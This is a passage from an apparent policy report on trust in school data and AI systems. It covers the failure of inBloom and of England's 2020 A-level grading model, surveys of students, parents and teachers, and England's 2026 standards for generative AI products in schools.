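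Louisiana withdrew that April, after protests and conflicting reports about whether districts were sending students' Social Security numbers to inBloom. By the end of May, Georgia, Kentucky and Delaware had also said they would not take part. North Carolina's only pilot district left in August. In November, voters in Jefferson County, Colorado, one of the most enthusiastic pilot districts, elected three school board members who opposed the project, and the county left too. About 40 New York districts asked to opt out even though this could cost them federal money. In March 2014, weeks after the state had won in court, the New York legislature banned the state from giving identifiable student data to any service like inBloom. inBloom announced the next month that it would close.

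#### Why it failed

Unlawful conduct explains little of this. The New York legislature changed the law to forbid what the judge had just allowed.

Bulger and colleagues put more weight on poor communication. The communications director of New York's education department kept asking what the system would do for a particular teacher or parent, and could not get examples. But Jefferson County had made videos, trained teachers and sent union officers to speak for the project, and it still left inBloom. Voters there were also angry about a tax increase, so the county is not a clear test of whether good communication was enough. Its former superintendent later thought that officials should have spent a year on community meetings first.

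The history also attributes inBloom's failure to the mood of the time, shaped especially by Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance and a theft of customer data from the retailer Target. The dates fit this explanation poorly. Four of the nine states had backed out before Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013, and only three were left when Target announced its breach in December.

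Parents' lack of any say fits the sequence of events better. The state had decided it could share the records without asking parents, so those who objected had to persuade politicians, who gave way. Haimson also rejected the suggestion that parents had been irrational. According to Education Week (2017), she and other opponents wanted evidence that sharing data improved learning before anyone did it on a large scale. FERPA did not require such evidence, and inBloom had no successful results to show. Bulger replied that "not understanding something is not a reason for not allowing it to happen."

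Most of the anger, though, was about data. Legislators responded with more rules on data, and by early 2017 they had introduced more than 400 student privacy bills in state legislatures. inBloom is therefore good evidence that people can distrust a system that a court has found lawful, but much weaker evidence that they do so because the rules neglect teaching.

### England's 2020 A-level grades

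In March 2020 the government cancelled A levels, the exams that English students usually take at 18 and that universities use to award places. It wanted the calculated grades to follow a national pattern similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual asked every school to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the students.

The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict their results, so for students in larger classes, who were the majority, Ofqual used the rankings and ignored the predicted grades.

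#### From a ranking to a grade

The method is set out in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Take an invented history class of 20 students, at a school where 60 students took history A level between 2017 and 2019. The exam boards would have worked out its grades like this:

1. **Start with the school's past results.** Of the 60 earlier students, 50 percent got a B or better.
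2. **Compare this year's class with earlier ones.** National data link results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, to A-level grades. Suppose that on GCSE results alone, 48 percent of the earlier students and 54 percent of this year's would be expected to get a B or better. This year's class looks 6 points stronger.
3. **Allow for missing records.** Only 18 of the 20 students have usable GCSE results, so the class gets 90 percent of the 6 points, which is 5.4. The prediction becomes 55.4 percent, or 11 students out of 20.
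4. **Apply the teachers' ranking.** The top 11 students get a B or better. The same sum for each of the other grades decides who gets what.
5. **Adjust to the national pattern.** Each student gets a notional mark, with the line for a B at 400. In this class the 11th student has about 409 and the 12th about 393. If there were too few Bs nationally, the exam boards could lower the line to 393 and the 12th student would move up to a B.

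If the national lines did not move, the class would get these results:

| Grade | Past students (60) | Teachers' grades (20) | Calculated grades (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Eight of the 20 students get one grade lower than their teachers predicted. The student ranked last drops from a D to an E, mainly because a few earlier students at the school got an E. The 12th student drops from a B to a C, but could have got a B with the same work at a school with better past results. Her own GCSE results count only as part of the class average.

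#### Small classes

The results of a few past students are a poor guide to how the next few will do, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It averaged the number of students in 2020 and the number in the past data using the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two. If the average was below 5, students got the grades their teachers gave them. If it was above 15, the statistics alone decided how many students got each grade. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual combined the teachers' grades with the statistics.

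If the same school has 8 music students this year and had 24 over the previous three years, the harmonic mean is 2 × 8 × 24 ÷ 32 = 12, so the teachers' grades count for 30 percent and the statistics for 70 percent. A school with a steady 3 students a year in a subject would have a mean of 4.5 and keep its teachers' grades. With a steady 10 students a year, the mean would be 15 and the teachers' grades would not count.

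Because teachers' grades were generous, students in small classes did better. The share of Latin students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in maths. Ofqual had foreseen this. It could have kept the national totals down by marking larger classes more harshly, but decided this would be unfair to the students in them.

Private schools tend to have smaller classes. The share of entries graded A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019 at private schools, compared with about 2 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. The model's rule for small classes favoured some types of school over others, although the model did not use school type.

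#### What Ofqual had checked

Ofqual carried out a data protection impact assessment and published a plain-language version as a privacy impact statement. In it, Ofqual (2020) relied on its statutory functions as the legal basis for using the data, though it cited the GDPR article on how long organisations may keep data instead of the one on public tasks. It argued that the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions did not apply, because teachers had ranked the students and exam board staff would review the results before approving them. That argument is reasonable, but the process could lower a student's predicted B to a C without requiring anyone to look at the student's work.

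The statement also said that people should not be "surprised by the processing taking place", because Ofqual had consulted on the model and found broad support for its aims and principles. But Ofqual planned to publish the final details only on results day, so students could not know beforehand how the model would calculate their grades.

Ofqual also looked beyond data protection. It ran the model on 2019 data, for which it knew the real results, to see whether errors were larger at schools with more girls, poorer students, disabled students or students from ethnic minorities. The effects were very small. In GCSE English language, for example, a school with a share of girls 10 percentage points higher would on average have been given a pass rate (grade 4 or above) 0.8 percentage points too low.

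These tests did not compare types of school. They also could not show how teachers' grades would affect fairness, because no comparable grades existed for 2019. Ofqual could only simulate generous teachers' grades, so it had no real data for testing the rule that benefited small classes.

Ofqual reported that 96.4 percent of final grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. But that includes a B lowered to a C, and a student can lose a university place over one grade. According to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*, almost 40 percent of teachers' assessments in England were lowered by at least one grade.

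#### The reversal

Students got their results on 13 August 2020. The next day the Equality and Human Rights Commission told Ofqual to publish a full breakdown of the model, as Tes' *Equality watchdog intervenes over A-level results* (2020) reports. Students protested, and some threatened legal action with support from the campaign groups Foxglove and the Good Law Project. On 17 August, according to AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020), the government gave way after anger over the lowered grades. Students then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

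The reversal came before any court had ruled on whether the model was lawful. A judge might have accepted Ofqual's argument about automated decisions or decided that ranking students was too small a human contribution.

#### Why students and parents rejected the grades

The Royal Statistical Society blamed a lack of transparency, which its vice-president Sharon Witherspoon said had distressed thousands of students and threatened to undermine trust in statistics (Research Live, *Statistics regulator to review exam results models*). The Office for Statistics Regulation later reviewed the exam models across the UK and concluded that transparency, communication and public acceptability matter as much to public confidence as technical design (quoted in FE Week, *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash*).

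Communication was poor at the end. On 15 August, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them the same day. But a clearer explanation of the algorithm in July might have started the protests earlier, because students would have learned that their school's past results could lower their grades.

The timing suggests that the opposition was mainly to the results. Ofqual's consultation had found broad support for the principles, but the government reversed its decision within days of students seeing their grades. A student could compare her calculated grade with her teacher's and see that she had lost a university place through no fault of her own.

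Ofqual's later research, summarised in FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), suggested that calculated grades would have kept the usual patterns of results between groups of students more closely than teachers' grades did. This is evidence against the charge that the model generally widened the gaps between groups, though keeping the usual patterns also keeps existing inequalities. The research doesn't address a student's complaint that she had no chance to earn a better grade than her school's record allowed.

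Under the remedy, every student got the higher of two grades, so the protests could have ended because the result was fairer or because nobody was worse off.

Students also had little say. Schools could appeal if they thought an exam board had applied the model wrongly, but that would not help a student who got a low grade from a correctly applied model. Students could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most university places that year.

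### What the two cases can show about trust

The two systems became famous because they failed, so they cannot show how often lawful systems lose public support. Measuring that would require following a group of lawful systems from the start, including those that drew no protest. inBloom shows that a favourable court ruling is not enough to keep a system going. The English case shows less about compliance because nobody tested the model's legality.

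The two cases are also weak evidence that a wider assessment would have saved either system. Ofqual had consulted the public and tested for bias between groups, which is more than data protection law alone required, and it still lost public confidence within days. Its checks covered averages across schools, but students objected to how it had treated them individually, so a wider assessment may also miss what people care about.

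No one measured trust before and after these events. A small group of determined parents led the campaign against inBloom, and most parents may have had no opinion. The withdrawals show what politicians thought they could defend. The Office for Statistics Regulation expressed concern in *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021) that the 2020 exams had damaged confidence in statistical models generally, but this concern is not survey evidence.

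Researchers do not seem to have documented a comparable system that followed the law and demonstrably kept public acceptance. After inBloom closed, private products such as Clever, ClassDojo and Edmodo took over some of its intended uses without similar opposition. Schools' use of these products is weak evidence of public trust, because parents may not have known what data they collected. Edmodo may not have complied with the law either, given the later advertising case against it.

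Ordinary exam grading in England may be a closer comparison. Every year exam boards predict the national pattern of grades from students' earlier results and use those predictions to help set grade boundaries. This has caused disputes, but no reversal like the one in 2020. In a normal year each student's own exam answers decide where she falls in the national pattern, whatever her school's past results.

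## Surveys and interviews on relationships and trust

inBloom and England's exam algorithm both lost public support, but nobody had measured how far people trusted either one beforehand. Pollsters have since asked students, teachers and parents many questions about AI in schools. Few of the questions concern trust itself. Most ask whether people worry about something or support a policy, and a mother can worry about a school's chatbot and still let her son use it.

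### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or institution, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. A parent may trust an app that sells her child's data, or distrust one that is safe and teaches well.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill applied this distinction to public services in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. She argued that more targets and inspections might not restore trust in professionals and could damage it by distorting their work. She has since argued that people should aim to trust those who deserve it and not those who don't, rather than to trust more, and that they need evidence they can judge for themselves to do this.

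In the Turkish chatbot experiment, some students trusted the chatbot too much. Those who practised with the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less, so greater confidence in it would have made matters worse. Favero and colleagues think such overtrust grows because AI tools seem reliable and write like people, which encourages students to accept their answers uncritically.

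Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may have good grounds to distrust an AI system even if it formally complies with every ethical principle. They say people's trust usually depends on the school that chose the software, the staff who use it and the procedures for complaining about it, as well as on the software itself. The paper offers a theory and design principles but no data.

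Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who study the regulation of technology, apply a similar distinction to EU law in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024). They argue that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Although officials can decide that a risk is acceptable, trust is up to citizens, and the authors doubt that regulation can produce it on demand. The European Commission's draft guidelines leave tutoring systems out of the high-risk category, so the company behind the maths chatbot could truthfully advertise that its product complies with the AI Act. A parent might, for example, take this to mean that someone had checked whether it teaches maths.

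### Connection between students and teachers

The most direct survey evidence on relationships comes from *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. Between June and August 2025, the center surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, and 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12. It recruited them online and used quotas and weighting to match the national population. It does not seem to have published a follow-up in 2026.

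Half of the students agreed that AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. The center also split students into three groups of similar size, according to how many uses of AI they reported in their classes:

| Statement | 0–1 uses | 2–3 uses | 4–6 uses | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in class makes me feel less connected to my teacher | 46% | 48% | 56% | 50% |
| When I don't understand something, I would rather work with AI than with a teacher | 25% | 38% | 52% | 38% |
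| I worry that an AI tool will treat me unfairly | 24% | 28% | 39% | 31% |

The figures rise with use, but even among students who reported little or no AI in their classes (the first row), nearly half agreed that AI in class made them feel less connected. Many of them had hardly any such classes to describe, so their answers probably mix experience with a general opinion of AI. Surveys also tend to get more agreement when they ask people to endorse a statement than when they ask a neutral question.

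The link with heavier use is a correlation, and another result from the same survey gives reason for caution about its cause. Among students who reported many uses of AI in class, 61 percent had heard of a deepfake of someone connected with their school, compared with 16 percent of those who reported few. Tutoring software could not plausibly account for that difference. Schools that use a lot of AI may differ in other ways, and students who report many uses of AI at school may be more inclined to answer yes to other questions about it. Either could also explain some of the rise in the table.

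In September 2026 the Center for Digital Thriving at Harvard published a report based on interviews with young people and a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 American teachers and principals. According to ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026), the researchers describe a "two-way suspicion" in which students and teachers suspect each other of using AI. This suspicion can erode trust whether or not anyone used it. Some students hid their AI use because they felt ashamed. Others deliberately handed in less than their best work for fear that a teacher would accuse them of cheating.

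Beck Tench, who led the research, told the broadcaster that teachers no longer get the questions that students now take to chatbots. A data protection review would not detect this loss. Her account is consistent with the American survey, in which some students would rather ask AI than a teacher, but the interviews cannot show how common this is. Students may have kept many of those questions to themselves before chatbots existed.

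#### Teachers' time

Teachers often report the opposite effect. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey, 55 percent agreed that AI gives teachers more time to interact directly with students. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 59 percent of educators had used AI tools in the past year. Of these, 64 percent, or about 38 percent of all educators surveyed, said AI had freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them.

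AI can save teachers time while students feel more distant from them. A teacher who saves two hours of lesson planning may spend them talking to students, catching up on other paperwork or going home earlier, and these surveys did not record how teachers used the time. Students may also object to teachers using AI to save time. About half of the students and half of the parents in *Hand in Hand* agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class is not really doing their job. Teachers who use AI could therefore lose respect even if their lessons improved.

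The center asked explicitly about trust in only one question. About one in ten teachers reported that using an AI system had damaged the school's trust with the community during the 2024–25 school year. Teachers who used AI for many purposes reported this more often. The center did not ask what had happened, so the damage could have come from a data leak, which compliance is supposed to prevent, or from an unfair grade.

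### Whether people worry more about privacy or learning

Defenders of compliance can cite surveys in which privacy comes first. In 2026 the National Parents Union, an American advocacy group, commissioned two national polls of 3,055 parents in total. In *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), it reports that 86 percent wanted to bar technology companies from "harvesting" children's data, the highest support for any policy it had tested. If the question used the word "harvesting", it encouraged parents to agree. But Prothero (2025), in *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds*, reports a similar result from a separate poll. Nearly seven in ten parents opposed giving AI software access to students' grades and other personal information.

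When the center asked parents in *Hand in Hand* what they wanted their child's school to tell them about AI, their first choice was also how the school would protect students' privacy, followed by its policy on using AI for assignments. Students most wanted to know what to do when an AI tool goes wrong, for instance by giving incorrect or biased results. Teachers wanted guidance on using the tools effectively.

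Other surveys find more worry about learning:

- Holquist (2026), in *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI*, analysed national survey data on American parents of middle and high school students. They expected schools to teach responsible use of AI but were concerned about how it might affect learning.
- Gaines (2026), in *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, reports an NPR/Ipsos poll in which most teachers worried that AI makes it harder for students to learn to think for themselves.
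- eSchool News (2026) describes a RAND survey of more than 1,000 students aged 12 to 29, taken in December 2025. Among female students, 75 percent said AI harmed critical thinking, compared with 59 percent of male students. Female students were also more likely to worry about cheating.

These surveys conflict less than they seem to, because which worry comes first depends largely on the question. A poll that asks only about children's data, or only about critical thinking, cannot show which of the two worries parents more. *Hand in Hand* shows how much the wording matters even with the same parents. Sixty-nine percent were concerned about the privacy and security of data that schools collect. On whether AI weakens skills such as writing and critical thinking, the figure was 72 percent in one version of the question and 63 percent in another, which asked specifically about regular conversations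 with chatbots. Privacy therefore ranks below skills with the first wording and above them with the second.

Parents were about twice as likely as teachers to be concerned about privacy (69 percent against 35 percent), with students in between at 49 percent. A school that consulted only its teachers would therefore probably underrate privacy. Teachers and parents were about equally worried about weaker skills. Students with a formal disability support plan were more concerned about privacy than other students (60 percent against 42 percent) and more likely to feel less connected to their teachers. Schools hold more sensitive records about these students, so a leak could harm them more.

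Open-ended questions avoid some of these problems because the researcher does not suggest a concern to respondents. The Swiss students whose essays Favero and colleagues analysed chose their own examples, and those who raised ethics wrote about authorship. One asked how a school could know that work was original. But the essay question was about learning, which steered students away from data almost as strongly as a privacy poll steers parents towards it. The essays are good evidence that some students think of ethics without thinking of data, but they don't establish that students in general are unconcerned about who holds their data.

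Parents who want to bar companies from collecting children's data want more than the GDPR or FERPA requires, since both let a school share pupils' records with a supplier under contract. Strong support for privacy therefore does not show that compliance with current law satisfies parents. In the National Parents Union's figures, 86 percent of parents wanted limits on companies and 85 percent wanted schools to teach AI safety, so at least 71 percent wanted both. This suggests that parents do not see data protection and teaching as competing aims.

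### A say in decisions

Parents and students also object to having no say in the choice. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey for IBM, questioned 1,019 educators and 1,029 parents in July. Seventy-seven percent of the parents thought they should have a say in how schools teach their children about AI, but only 20 percent reported clear guidance on how schools were doing so. Sixteen percent said schools were adapting well to AI, a result with no obvious benefit to IBM, which sells AI.

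Parents and teachers disagree more about whether parents should have a right to refuse AI tools than about any worry over AI. In *Hand in Hand*, 72 percent of parents and 43 percent of teachers agreed that parents should be able to opt their child out of AI tools before a class uses them. Teachers have a practical reason to hesitate, because a lesson built around a tool is hard to run if some pupils may not use it. The GDPR's public task basis and FERPA's school official exception both settle this disagreement in the school's favour.

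Eighty-nine percent of teachers told the Center for Democracy & Technology that their school monitored students' online activity, but only 50 percent of parents said their child's school did, and a quarter were not sure. Parents cannot object to software they don't know about, so a lack of complaints does not necessarily mean that they trust the school.

In England, pupils had some influence over the rules. Before the Department for Education updated its product safety standards in January 2026, Connected by Data held discussions with pupils about generative AI in education. Davies reports in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that pupils wanted a "schools mode" for AI tools. The department's new expectation that products should not give full solutions by default matches that idea. Pupils also wanted proof that tools were safe, accurate and fair before schools used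 them. They expected the government to provide this assurance, but also wanted a say in the decisions.

These requests give some support to both the critics and the defenders of compliance. The request for hints before answers concerns pedagogy, while the AI Act will require tests of accuracy and bias for high-risk systems. Davies works for an organisation that promotes public involvement in decisions about data, and he does not say how many pupils held each view. Still, pupils in a discussion have time to explain what they want, and a poll with preset options might never have included a schools mode.

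### British parents and linked family records

Some of the best evidence on trust in particular institutions predates ChatGPT. British councils can link a family's records from schools, health services, social work and the police, and may use algorithms to predict which children are at risk of problems such as dropping out of education. To study what parents think of this, Rosalind Edwards, Val Gillies and Sarah Gorin commissioned a representative survey of 843 parents in 2020 and held group discussions and individual interviews. They report their findings in Livingstone and Pothong's essay collection *Education Data Futures* (2022).

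Only 47 percent of parents trusted their council's education service to join up records about families. More parents trusted children's social workers, early years services and the police to do so. Edwards and her colleagues suggest that parents may be reacting to the way schools monitor behaviour, but the survey did not test this. Eighty-one percent thought services should tell parents how they use the data, and 60 percent thought they should ask permission before joining records. Among Black parents and lone parents, 66 percent wanted to be asked.

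In the interviews, parents in professional jobs, particularly White parents, tended to see linked records as a way to protect children in other families. One said that people with nothing to hide had no problem. These parents trusted the system partly because they did not expect anyone to use it on them, so their trust is weak evidence that the system deserved it.

Parents with more reason to expect attention from services were warier. Seventy-nine percent of Black parents and 63 percent of lone parents doubted that services' information about families was always accurate. One mother found that her child's school had recorded a medical condition as possible abuse by her. When she used her legal right to request the records, she was told she could not have all of them, and the school told her it had destroyed the file. She feared that another agency would act on the error. Data protection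 law requires organisations to keep accurate records and, with exceptions, to let people see their own, so if her account is right, she needed better compliance with that law.

Another mother, whose teenage son was getting support after his parents' divorce, feared that his teachers would read about it and treat him as a difficult child. Even if the record were accurate and shared lawfully, the teachers might expect less of him. Her worry closely resembles the case of the adviser who takes a risk score as proof of what he already believed. Black parents in professional jobs similarly worried that staff would interpret their children's records through racist stereotypes.

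These parents' distrust came from both failures to comply with the law and harms that compliance would not address. The study is limited as evidence about AI in schools because the survey asked about several public services, the interviews were with families who had sought or received help, and 2020 was an unusual year.

### Certificates, labels and privacy notices

Some writers on AI in education assume that formal safeguards produce trust. Shen (2025), in *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments*, proposes privacy laws and independent certification of AI products, among other frameworks, and concludes that these measures allow schools "to adopt with trust". The chapter contains no data on whether schools or parents respond this way.

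An experiment could test which assurances matter to parents. Researchers would describe the same maths chatbot to a large number of parents, split at random into four groups. One group would get only the description. Each of the others would also be told one fact, either that the chatbot had passed a data protection audit, that teachers can read every conversation, or that pupils who used it did better in an unaided exam. All the parents would then be asked whether they would let their child use it.

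aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas* (2026) catalogues 360 studies of attitudes to AI in American schools and of its use there, published between January 2023 and August 2026, and its overview singles out a handful of related experiments. One randomly labelled a tutor as AI or human for students, parents and teachers. Others varied the information parents received, the way researchers described or labelled AI to educators, or whether a teacher endorsed it to students. As the atlas describes them, none varied whether a product had passed a legal or technical check. Someone may have run such a test outside this catalogue, for example on university students, but trust in certified educational AI seems to rest on assumption so far.

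Most entries in the catalogue cannot establish cause and effect because 302 of the 360 are surveys. Only 81 entries used random sampling, which a survey needs for a reliable margin of error. Parents are the least studied group, with 67 studies, compared with 148 for students.

A data protection certificate could lead parents to trust a chatbot that lowers exam scores. Suppose that 50 percent of parents would accept an unlabelled chatbot and 70 percent would accept a certified one. Both chatbots in the Turkish experiment handled data identically, so both would earn the certificate. Acceptance would then rise by 20 percentage points for both, including the one that lowered exam scores. A certificate makes parents' trust better placed only if it covers what they are relying on, and parents who see a general seal of approval may assume that it covers teaching.

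### Whether neglecting teaching costs trust

The critics' third claim is that frameworks damage trust because they leave out pedagogy and social effects. Surveys show that many people worry about such effects, and interviews show how suspicion or labelling can strain a relationship, but neither connects the worry to what a framework contains. People are unlikely to lose trust over gaps in rules they do not know, and Common Sense Media reports that many American teenagers do not understand even their own school's rules on AI.

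In a Gallup survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, nearly three-quarters of the school students said their schools had rules on using AI for schoolwork, up from 51 percent a year earlier, Education Week reports. Young people's excitement about AI fell over the same year, according to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*. These trends show little about whether the rules affected trust, because excitement is not the same as trust and might have fallen further without the rules. Respondents may also have been thinking of their jobs, since nearly half of those in work thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits.

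A better test would ask the same questions about trust before and after the rules took effect, comparing schools whose rules cover teaching with similar schools whose rules cover only data. New York City's ban, which stops after eighth grade, allows a similar comparison between parents of eighth and ninth graders, who are otherwise much alike. The result would apply only to a ban, which is a blunter rule than most critics want.

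The claim also depends on people noticing the harm, which the learning experiments give reason to doubt. The Turkish students who relied on the ordinary chatbot got much higher practice marks, and homework scores in the Chinese study rose while exam scores fell. A parent who sees better homework, finished sooner, has reason to trust the tool more. Families may learn of the harm only at an exam one or two years later, and may then blame the exam or the child. Rules that don't address learning could leave schools with more trust than they deserve for a long time. That harm differs from the one the critics describe, and it would not show up in a survey as distrust.

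## Attempts to assess effects beyond data protection

Some governance measures address AI's effects on learning. Since January 2026, England's product safety standards for generative AI have covered how far a chatbot should go in solving a problem for a pupil and how it should behave towards a pupil who is lonely. A separate government-funded pilot asked edtech companies to show that their products help teaching. Both go well beyond data protection and count against the claim that governance leaves out pedagogy, though neither binds suppliers.

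### England's product safety standards

England's first version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), listed "expectations" for suppliers on filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, intellectual property, testing and governance. It was already wider than the GDPR because it included filtering and complaints procedures. But a chatbot that solved every equation as soon as a pupil typed it could have met every expectation. The department also stressed that it was not prescribing how suppliers should achieve the outcomes it wanted.

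A year later the department renamed the expectations "standards" and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The new sections of the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) prescribe product behaviour in detail:

| Issue | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much help a pupil gets | No rule | Hints or partial steps first, and a full solution only after a genuine attempt |
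| Cognitive offloading | Not mentioned | The product detects it and reports it to teachers |
| Time spent | No limit | Default time limits, including a hard limit that only staff can lift |
| Personality | No rule | No "I think", and no names or avatars that suggest a person, except in short role play |
| Distress | Alert staff to possible safeguarding disclosures | Also look for negative language, night-time use and repeated refusal to end a session |
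| Flattery and pressure | No rule | Barred for both pupils and teachers |
| Existing law or official guidance cited | In every section | In the seven older sections, but in none of the four new ones |

Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'* that Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, told a summit in London that AI "must encourage, not spoon feed". Phillipson defended the rules on personality by citing research that children trust and confide too much in machines that copy human social cues, and the rules on mental health by pointing to publicised cases linking chatbots with self-harm.

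### What the maths chatbot would have to change

The maths chatbot described earlier gives hints and never a final answer, so it would already meet the central rule on cognitive development, but it would still have to change how it gives hints. If a pupil types 3(x − 4) = 18, it should first ask her to try a step. If she is stuck, it can suggest dividing both sides by 3, and later show her that x − 4 = 6. She should then solve for x herself.

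Under the rule, suppliers also should not offer complete worked examples by default. This may be too strict for beginners, because psychologists have found since the 1980s that novices often learn more from studying a full solution than from attempting the problem unaided. The department allows exceptions in specific cases, but its one example is reviewing prior knowledge, which does not help a child learning equations for the first time.

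The company would also have to tell teachers how often pupils try to hand over their thinking and how much of it the chatbot does for them. The department gives four examples of what to detect: clicking a button that reveals a solution, pasting text into an answer box, accepting an auto-complete suggestion of more than a few words, and choosing an option such as "complete this for me". These actions are easy to count, but the count would miss a pupil who asks for one hint after another until only the arithmetic is left. It would also include a pupil who wrote her own answer in another program and pasted it in. A pupil who photographs each problem and sends it to a chatbot on her phone would not appear in the report at all, and might seem to be working independently.

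The most ambitious demand is a published child-development impact plan, with design hypotheses, outcome measures and review intervals. The company might predict that pupils who have to try a first step will need fewer hints by Christmas, measure this with 20 equations solved on paper, and review the results every term. A company that did this properly would have to answer several questions that the GDPR and the AI Act leave open. However, the department does not ask for a comparison with pupils who don't use the product. It wants experts to monitor the effects on learners and suppliers to publish records of expert oversight, but it does not require suppliers to publish the results of that monitoring, so a supplier could arguably satisfy the wording with a short statement of what it intends to do.

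### Who enforces the standards

Each of the older sections ends with a list of laws and official guidance that the standards help schools or suppliers follow. The privacy section refers to the UK GDPR, which the ICO enforces, and the filtering section to the Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. The intellectual property section refers to the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, under which a copyright owner can sue. A supplier that ignores one of these sections may also be breaking the law.

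The four new sections have no such list. If a chatbot gives complete answers to a whole year group, the department can point to its standards, but no regulator has a rule to apply. Data protection rules come closest to applying to manipulation, because under the ICO's Children's Code, online services should not nudge children into giving up unnecessary personal data. The code does not cover nudging children to keep chatting for its own sake, or praising every idea they have.

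The standards as a whole are non-statutory, and the department leaves suppliers responsible for meeting them, so uptake has depended on goodwill. In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Bett UK conference*, Phillipson welcomed the cooperation of Microsoft, the education company Pearson and BESA, the educational suppliers' trade association. When the update came out, Davies suspected that many of the tools then in schools would not yet meet it.

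A school could make the standards binding on a supplier by writing them into its contract. But each school would have to negotiate that clause separately with companies such as Google and Microsoft. English schools have been in the same weak bargaining position over data protection, even though the law was on their side.

### Monitoring for harm and protecting privacy

Assessing whether a child depends on a chatbot requires recording how the child uses it. Under the 2026 standards, products should log prompts and responses, record how long each pupil spends using them, and measure how personal and emotional that use is without disclosing what the pupil wrote. They should also produce reports on every learner's engagement, though the great majority give no cause for concern. Under the same standards, suppliers should store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, let only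 authorised staff see the data, and use it for nothing else.

A supplier could limit the data it keeps and still help teachers detect offloading. A class of 30 that uses the maths chatbot twice a week for 12 weeks produces 720 conversations, more than a teacher is likely to read. For each one, the company could keep the date, the minutes spent, the number of problems and the number of full solutions requested, and delete the rest. The teacher could then see, for example, that a pupil had requested full solutions to 14 of his last 20 problems. She would not see whether he was bored, ill or confused by negative numbers. To find out, she could ask him or, if the company had kept them, read his conversations.

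Distress is harder to detect with little data. Software has to scan everything a pupil types to pick up a phrase such as "no one will help", and it needs her login times to detect a run of late nights. An alert that she may be depressed is probably health data, which the law protects more strictly. The department points suppliers to a provision of the Data Protection Act 2018 that covers processing to safeguard children, so the processing may be lawful. But the software will make mistakes, and a pupil drafting an essay on Hamlet's thoughts of suicide could set off the same alert. Under the ICO's code, services should also tell children clearly that someone is monitoring them. Some children will then stop writing anything personal, or take their worries to an app that no school monitors.

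The companies that would do this monitoring do not have a reassuring record. The EDDS Institute found systems that continuously collected behavioural observations and developmental indicators, and passed some of them through AI features that produced interpretations of the child. In several cases its auditors could not verify that the data were necessary for the educational purpose. If the department asks such companies for more monitoring before anyone checks what they do with the data they already have, the attempt to protect children from one harm could expose them to another.

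Schools could avoid part of the conflict by separating two tasks. Finding out whether a product harms learning in general requires a sample of pupils, a term or more and a test taken without the product. A company could recruit 40 classes, tell the parents, link the chatbot's logs to the test results and delete the links afterwards. Noticing that a particular child is in trouble requires a record about that child for as long as they use the product. The department's standards ask for continuous records on everyone for both purposes, but a supplier that ran good trials could arguably justify keeping much less.

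### A pilot that asked for evidence about teaching

The EdTech Evidence Board assessed whether a product was useful. The Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body for teachers, planned to run the pilot from April 2025 to March 2026 with funding from the Department for Education. A small number of edtech companies submitted portfolios of evidence, and a trained panel judged them against draft criteria, which the college published as *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026).

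Six of the 12 criteria are conditions of entry. A product has to comply with data protection law and meet safety, accessibility and cybersecurity requirements, among others, before the panel will look at it. The other six concern teaching:

1. Does the company use research to evaluate and develop the product?
2. Does the product meet a real educational need?
3. Does evidence inform its teaching method?
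4. Can schools and colleges use it effectively?
5. Can it improve teaching or learning?
6. Does it have positive effects on teachers or learners?

Each of the six criteria has sub-criteria, which get harder as a company gathers more evidence. Under the last one, reviewers look for signs that the company has checked for negative effects, for instance on thinking, motivation or mental health. They also look for long-term results and for benefits to disadvantaged pupils. The data protection impact assessment leaves out almost all of these effects.

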